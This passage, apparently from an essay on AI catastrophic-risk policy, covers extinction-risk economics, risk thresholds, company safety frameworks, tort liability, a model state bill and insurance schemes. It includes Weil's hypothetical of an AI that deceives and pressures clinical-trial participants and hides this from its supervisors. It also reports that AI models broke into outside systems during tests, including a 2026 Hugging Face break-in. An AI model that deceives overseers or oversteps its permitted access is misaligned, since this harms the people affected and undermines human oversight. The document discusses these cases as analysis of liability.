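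The philosopher Stephen Gardiner instead requires a threat to be realistic before maximin applies to it. Sunstein finds this puzzling, since calling a threat unrealistic already means judging its probability. But regulators can make that rough judgment from evidence about the mechanism. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid has partial precedents, since models have already broken into outside systems during tests, whereas a supernatural catastrophe caused by a chatbot has none.

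The objection that a probability is too small to matter is a good one against a claimed chance of 1 in 10^20, but much weaker against the published forecasts for AI. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 260, and people routinely insure against risks of that size. Critics of these forecasts have a better argument when they say that nobody can know such numbers.

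### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models how long society should keep using advanced AI, given its benefits and dangers. In his simplest version, consumption grows by 10% a year while society uses the technology, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society can stop at any time, keep its gains and face no further risk.

An extra year of AI raises consumption by 10% from then on. It also puts every future year of life at a 1% risk. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, society should continue as long as

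growth rate / yearly risk > v

Jones starts by valuing a year of life at six times what a person consumes in a year. The ratio of growth to risk is 10, which is higher, so society should begin using AI. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

The stopping date depends mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more, which economists measure with a parameter called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and if γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before.

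| γ | Years of AI use | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

In the model, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if γ is 1, but should stop using the technology after less than five years if γ is 2. Economists often use values between 1 and 3, so the model can produce very different policies for the same technology and yearly danger.

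A modest change in the danger can also reverse the decision. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should never start using the technology. If the yearly risk is 0.5% and γ is 1, the formula gives 140 years of use and a total extinction risk of about 50%. The safer technology leads to a higher total risk because people use it for much longer.

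Very large gains do not always justify large risks. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and even infinite consumption would raise it only from 6 to 7 on the model's scale. A society offered infinite wealth overnight should then accept at most a 1-in-7 chance of extinction. If γ is 1, well-being has no upper limit, and the society should accept any chance of extinction short of certainty, because the unlimited gain dominates the calculation as the unlimited loss does in the dismal theorem.

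Jones finds that people should accept more risk if AI also helps them live longer. A person who has a 1% chance of dying each year and discounts the future by a further 1% a year has a discounted life expectancy of 50 years, and halving the death rate raises it to about 67. Someone who cared only about their own life would accept up to a 25% chance of immediate death for that gain. The calculation treats extinction as no worse than everyone dying separately, so anyone who also values future generations should accept much less risk.

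In the model, the result also depends heavily on whether benefits last. The AI system that brings $1 trillion in each year of use failed the earlier test against extinction. If each year of use instead made the world permanently 1% richer, the ratio of growth to risk would be 1% divided by 0.1%, or 10, and Jones's rule would allow the system, at least at first. Economic growth from new knowledge tends to last, unlike the benefit of a year of cheap customer service.

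Jones's model assumes that the growth rate and the danger are known and fixed, and that society can stop whenever it likes. But safety research might reduce the danger, and competition might make stopping impossible. His later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), assumes that spending can lower the risk. He finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year is justified under most of the assumptions he considers, even if future generations count for nothing. On his account, a society can have good reason to use AI and still be spending far too little on making it safe.

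### Setting a limit for AI

Instead of repeating such calculations for every system, a regulator could set a maximum tolerable risk in advance, as nuclear regulators do. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung examine this idea in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Their example, with the numbers left blank, is a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points.

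Koessler and her co-authors contrast risk thresholds with capability thresholds, which name something a model can do, such as giving a beginner substantial help in making a biological weapon. A risk threshold addresses what people care about, but it requires an estimate of risk that may be unreliable. A capability is easier to test, but the same capability can be fairly safe behind strong safeguards and very dangerous without them. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, because the public bears it.

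The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants AI developers to meet numerical safety standards like those for nuclear plants. He argues that the limit for human extinction should be far stricter than the one-in-a-million guideline for large releases from new reactors, and has suggested around one in 100 million a year. An AI system with a 0.1% yearly chance of killing everyone would exceed that limit by a factor of 100,000.

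Whether Russell's figure is strict depends on what it is compared with. It would give each person a yearly risk of death of one in 100 million, a hundredth of the level that Britain's HSE treats as broadly acceptable. But HSE's criterion for accidents that kill many people, if extended from 50 deaths to eight billion, would allow a yearly extinction risk of only one in 800 billion. HSE did not intend its criterion for such a case, and no test could show that an AI system met either figure.

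Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, identify a more basic problem with borrowing industrial methods. They write that if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". Every such model would then get the worst possible rating, whether its chance of causing extinction was 10% or one in a trillion, and a safeguard that made extinction a thousand times less likely would not improve the rating.

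Feakins and colleagues suggest ALARP, the British test of whether a safety measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, as a solution. This would at least favour safeguards that make extinction less likely. But it only partly solves the problem, because reducing an infinite expected harm is worth any finite cost. A regulator would still have to give extinction a finite value, or set a probability below which developers could stop adding safeguards.

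AI companies' own frameworks have mostly avoided these choices by using capability thresholds. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and Anthropic has tied its safeguards to AI Safety Levels. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That definition specifies the size of a harm, but none of the three companies' frameworks from 2024 and 2025 stated a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

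Elon Musk's company xAI published numerical limits in its 2025 framework. One required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with dangerous biology. This limits how often the safeguards fail in a test, which does not directly measure the chance of an epidemic. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define what level of systemic risk they will accept, but they choose the level themselves.

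Feakins and colleagues describe safety methods in which a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the danger that remains after all reasonable precautions. At a British chemical works, that decision has to stay within limits set by the Health and Safety Executive. An AI company that writes its own thresholds judges both how much risk its model poses and how much the rest of the world should tolerate.

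## Who should bear losses too large to pay for?

An AI company would have more reason to judge its own risks carefully if it had to pay for the harm it caused. But no company can pay more than it owns. An accident that costs $200 billion and one that costs $5 trillion would both bankrupt a developer worth $100 billion, so its owners have no financial reason to care which is more likely.

The size of this gap depends on how likely very large losses are. The table is calculated for losses that follow a Pareto distribution starting at $1 million, with a maximum of $10 trillion per accident.

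| Tail exponent | Average loss per accident | Average the $100 billion developer could pay | Share of expected harm it could not pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | $3 million | $3 million | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | $17 million | $12.5 million | 27% |
| 0.74 | $251 million | $74 million | 71% |

The lowest exponent is the estimate for cyber events, based on insurance claims. If AI losses had the same tail, about 70% of the expected harm would fall on victims or taxpayers, even if every victim sued and won.

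Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives an example of how this weakens the incentive to be careful. A developer with $5 billion in assets can choose between three safety programmes for a model that could do $200 billion of damage. The last two columns below show each programme's cost plus the expected damage, first for society and then for a company that is strictly liable but can lose only $5 billion.

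| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total for society | Total for the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the basic one is best for the company. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, thinks negligence law works better here, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. On his figures, that holds only if courts don't require too much care. If they accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the company will buy it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. If they require the comprehensive one, the company will do better to stay with the basic programme and risk bankruptcy.

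A lawsuit can make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer awaiting a judgment it cannot pay has little left to lose, so it may gamble on a risky new model that could earn enough to save the company.

### Does frontier AI meet the legal test?

Frontier AI would meet the current American test only if it posed a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care, and was not in common usage. The break-ins of 2026 made serious harm easier to foresee, but they are weaker evidence that such harm would happen despite reasonable care.

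The requirement that an activity not be in common usage may become harder to meet. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more developers, including some outside the United States, learn to build them. That spread would weaken the legal case for strict liability even as it increased the danger to the public.

He also points out that courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. The third Restatement's commentary gives the example of guns, and attributes the danger to improper use rather than to the sale. A developer whose customer uses a model to attack a power station could argue that it is in the same position as a gun shop.

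That argument would not help a developer that tests a model's hacking ability on its own computers, because the developer is the user. Such tests are also not in common usage, since few organizations run them. The Hugging Face break-in therefore fits much of the legal test for strict liability, but it exposed data and injured nobody. Under current law, a court would probably reject strict liability for releasing a general-purpose model, but it might accept strict liability for a dangerous test that led to deaths or wrecked equipment.

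California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). This is essentially an accusation of carelessness, so a court could decide the case without ruling on whether AI is ultra-hazardous. In early December the suit was still too new for a court to have decided who was at fault.

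### A bill for catastrophic harm

Legislatures don't have to wait for courts to apply the test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that the advocacy group published in July 2026 for American states to adopt, would simply declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would then be strictly liable for any harm that reaches one of four thresholds:

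- the deaths of 100 or more people
- serious injury or illness to 500 or more people
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

The bill covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, though each state could change that figure. If one company builds a model and another substantially retrains it, victims could recover the full sum from either, and the companies would divide the cost. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified versions. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

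The bill would impose no liability on customers, cloud providers or universities, although other laws would still apply to them. Porcaro, by contrast, would let victims sue the user as well. The institute concentrates on developers because they use contract clauses to pass liability to customers who can do little to test the models. The bill would void those clauses.

Deaths and injuries count towards the thresholds whether they come from one event or accumulate over a year, so the bill would also cover harms that nobody would call a disaster. Suppose hundreds of millions of people ask a model for medical advice, and in one year its answers cause 120 deaths and prevent 5,000. The developer would be strictly liable for the 120 deaths, and the lives saved would not reduce its liability.

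The bill would change little for the largest losses. It doesn't require developers to carry insurance, so a developer worth $20 billion would still have nothing more to lose once the damage passed $20 billion. Nor would it make a developer pay more for a small accident that nearly became a catastrophe.

### Charging for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that nobody can collect damages for an uninsurable catastrophe after it happens. He would therefore make developers pay for the *risk* of such a catastrophe when they cause a smaller accident that reveals that risk. Courts would award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

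Weil imagines an AI that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 people, who each suffer a loss of $100,000, so compensation comes to $10 million. But an AI willing to deceive its supervisors might have done far worse. If the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm from that risk was

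0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

American law does not allow this. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. In Weil's example the ratio is 200 to one. He thinks state courts could relax the requirement of malice or recklessness themselves, but he prefers legislation, so that developers know the rules before an accident.

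The award also depends on an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can check. A jury that put the chance at 2% instead of 0.2% would award $20 billion. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes its estimate after a failure has provided new evidence. This is a fair answer to people who would prefer a regulator, but the jury's estimate still can't be checked.

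A $2 billion award makes the developer pay for the whole risk only if the system is certain to cause a smaller accident first. If the chance of a smaller accident is 10%, the developer would pay only $200 million on average, a tenth of the expected harm. To bring the average up to $2 billion, courts would have to award $20 billion each time. If the chance is 1%, the award would have to be $200 billion, which would bankrupt most companies. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if such accidents are rare.

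Developers might also make them rare without making catastrophe less likely. Suppose the chance of a smaller accident is 10%, the award is $20 billion, and a developer can afford one of two safety measures that cost the same:

| Measure | Chance of a smaller accident | Expected punitive damages | Expected harm from catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 10% | $2 billion | $2 billion |
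| Filter that blocks the usual small failures | 1% | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Research that fixes half of the underlying problem | 5% | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The developer will choose the filter, which leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged and removes most of the warnings. Weil acknowledges that the cheapest ways to prevent accidents whose damages a developer could pay might do little to reduce the uninsurable risk, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. Courts could reduce the problem by awarding more damages when the measures that would have prevented a small accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely. But they would need to know how the small accident and the catastrophic risk were connected, which is hard to establish when nobody understands how the model works.

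### Costs without the benefits

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it would make developers bear all the costs of a general-purpose technology when they receive only part of its benefits. He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. A few users will harm themselves with the information.

Suppose these answers are worth $50 million a year to the people who ask, cause $10 million of harm and earn the developer $2 million. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $8 million a year by answering, so it would train the model to refuse, and the public would be $40 million worse off. Under negligence law, the developer would pay only if giving the answers were unreasonable, which it is not in this case.

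The same reasoning applies to a model that writes code or suggests diagnoses to doctors. Ramakrishnan cites vaccines, where he thinks liability has probably driven useful products off the market or reduced their supply.

Weil and Shavell both reply that governments should subsidize the benefits and still make companies pay for the harm. Weil considers it a badly targeted subsidy to let companies harm others without paying for it. Developers can also often reduce the harm without giving up much of the benefit, in which case strict liability mainly pushes them to do so.

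Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change whether the developer answers questions about medicine doses. If the government gave the developer $100 million a year, refusing to answer would still save it $8 million. Only a payment tied to those answers would help, and a government would need enormous expertise to set the right payment for every useful thing a model can do. He is right about the incentive, and nobody has proposed a workable way to set such payments.

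His objection is much weaker against a law limited to catastrophes, because one person's misuse of a medicine would not trigger such a law. The objection would apply to the model bill mainly because the bill adds up deaths over a year.

Ramakrishnan has other arguments against the narrower kind of law. A model that can find flaws in software is useful to a hospital's security team as well as to a criminal, so a developer strictly liable for attacks might withhold it from both. Ramakrishnan also argues that it is hard to say which abilities are abnormally dangerous. The ability to attack a power grid without human help presumably is, but the ability to find errors in complicated code might not be. The model bill avoids part of this problem by defining the harm in numbers, though it still has to define which models could cause it.

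Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about what negligence law can cover. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures will come from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, so no court could name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be careless. He cites Lord Reid, a judge in the House of Lords, who said in 1951 that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot avoid creating a substantial risk to others.

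He would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a serious crime for a person, such as stealing money, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. This would help victims who cannot afford experts to examine the model, but a careful developer could still defend itself.

But Ramakrishnan does not think any form of liability is enough. Lawsuits give companies a reason not to investigate their own models, because a worrying test result can later show that they knew of the danger. They can even favour publishing a model's weights, which is riskier than keeping the model on the developer's computers. The developer's records may prove that a criminal used a model on those computers, but if the criminal runs a copy of published weights, victims may never find out which model was responsible.

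For these reasons, and because developers can go bankrupt, he wants rules that apply before any harm occurs. Developers would have a legal duty to investigate and reduce their risks, and officials or independent experts would have the power to check that they did. In 2024 he had called tort law the best way to regulate AI and thought detailed regulation might be premature. He changed his view because dangerous capabilities have begun to emerge.

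Weil thinks that regulators know too little about frontier models to write good rules, and that rules mostly enforce precautions people already understand. A developer that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to look for new precautions. Strict liability has this advantage only for accidents the developer could survive financially.

### The nuclear bargain

The American nuclear industry faced the same problem in the 1950s. Electricity companies would not build reactors without insurance, and no insurer could cover the worst accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), caps liability for radiation damage at the maximum amount of insurance available to the industry. The paper treats civilian nuclear power as the most direct parallel to frontier AI.

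Trout and colleagues describe three layers of cover. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million. If that runs out, the industry as a whole provides about $13 billion more, whichever company had the accident. The government is responsible for losses beyond that, though the Act leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims.

Together, the first two layers would cover about 8% of the cost of Fukushima, using the earlier estimate of $166 billion, although not all of that cost was damage to third parties. The cap therefore leaves the public to bear most of the losses from the most extreme accidents. In return, victims can claim from a fund that doesn't depend on one company's finances, and every reactor owner has a stake in the safety of the others.

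In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, so victims would not have to prove fault. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims would claim from the developer and not from its customers or suppliers. Liability would be capped, and developers would have to buy insurance up to the cap.

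Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits a company's liability. A legal limit set higher than that, and backed by compulsory insurance, can make the company more careful. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 0.2% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $150 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would reduce expected damage by $500 million a year, but it would reduce the uninsured developer's own expected loss by only $50 million, which is less than the safeguard costs.

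| | Unlimited liability, no insurance | Liability limited to $200 billion, fully insured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most that victims could collect | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| Yearly cost of the risk to the developer | $100 million | $400 million premium |
| Yearly saving from the safeguard | $50 million | $200 million |
| Does the developer buy it? | No | Yes |

The second column assumes that the insurer sets the premium equal to the expected loss and lowers it when the developer installs the safeguard. An insurer that could not tell a safe model from a dangerous one would charge the same premium for both, so a developer would gain nothing by paying for the safeguard.

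Trout expects insurers to work hard to distinguish safer AI companies from riskier ones, because there will be too few accidents for them to rely on past claims. Nuclear insurers send specialized engineers to inspect plants and advise the owners. Insurers usually hesitate to fund safety research that would also benefit their competitors, but they would have to pool their money to cover catastrophic AI risks, which would remove most of the competition. Trout also argues that the companies that push ahead fastest are likely to underestimate the danger most. Having to pay a premium would make them face an insurer's estimate of that danger.

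Weil rejects the nuclear model. He says engineers know how to make reactors safe, so a law about reactors can concentrate on compensating victims, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI safe. He therefore wants developers and their insurers to bear all the losses, however large. He too favours compulsory insurance, with the required amount rising with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not buy this insurance, or raise enough capital to replace it, would not be allowed to release the model.

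Trout thinks a limit much above $200 billion would make companies do less without making them more careful, because premiums would become prohibitive. Weil accepts that result if nobody is willing to bear the risk. They disagree about whether a developer should be able to go ahead when no private investor or insurer will bear the losses from the worst outcome.

### What insurers would cover

Both plans depend on somebody selling the insurance. Trout and colleagues, who include staff of insurers and AI companies, expect private markets to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, such as a failure at a major supplier. They expect virtually no cover for more costly catastrophes, such as a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen. The $200 billion limit that Trout discussed in 2024 is four times the $50 billion threshold.

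Insurance works by pooling many losses that rarely happen together. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion a year by selling 1,000 policies at $1 million each. It can easily pay a few claims of $20 million. But an event that cost its customers $100 billion would use up a century of premiums, and if all the customers relied on the same model, each new policy would add to the loss. The insurer would need to hold a huge reserve against such an event, and the cost of doing so would push premiums beyond what most customers would pay.

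Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about ordinary AI failures, and think businesses could buy cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Most of the risk now sits in older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, and some insurers have begun to exclude it. If insurers withdrew suddenly, that alone could do great damage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in.

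Frontier developers could raise more money by insuring each other through a jointly owned company, as nuclear operators do for some of their risks. But there are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. If five of them pledged $10 billion each, the fund would reach only $50 billion, the level at which private cover is likely to run out. An accident large enough to use up the fund might also scare customers and investors away from all five developers just when they had to pay.

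Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues expect these bonds to remain a small part of the market, since they provide only about 0.5% of cover for cyber risks. Limiting punitive damages would make liability easier to insure, but Weil wants to expand them so that developers pay for near misses.

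That leaves governments, which would probably have to help after a huge disaster whether or not they had promised to. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that states already back private insurers for nuclear accidents, but questions whether public money should cover private AI risks. Tran thinks the public benefits of AI are less clear than those of vaccines and low-carbon electricity. Much of the harm could also occur abroad. An American fund might not help people in Southeast Asia who received dangerous advice from a local company's chatbot built on an American model.

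If a government will bear the risk anyway, it can charge for it in advance. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of an AI disaster that leaves the government with a $1 trillion bill. A fair premium for the whole industry would be $1 billion a year. Trout and colleagues report that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest net income, while free federal support for terrorism insurance seems to have encouraged some carelessness. They suggest that governments could also demand better security and more openness in return for their support. But a government would need to inspect developers' models to charge safer developers less, and it would have to estimate the same small probabilities that insurers struggle to estimate.
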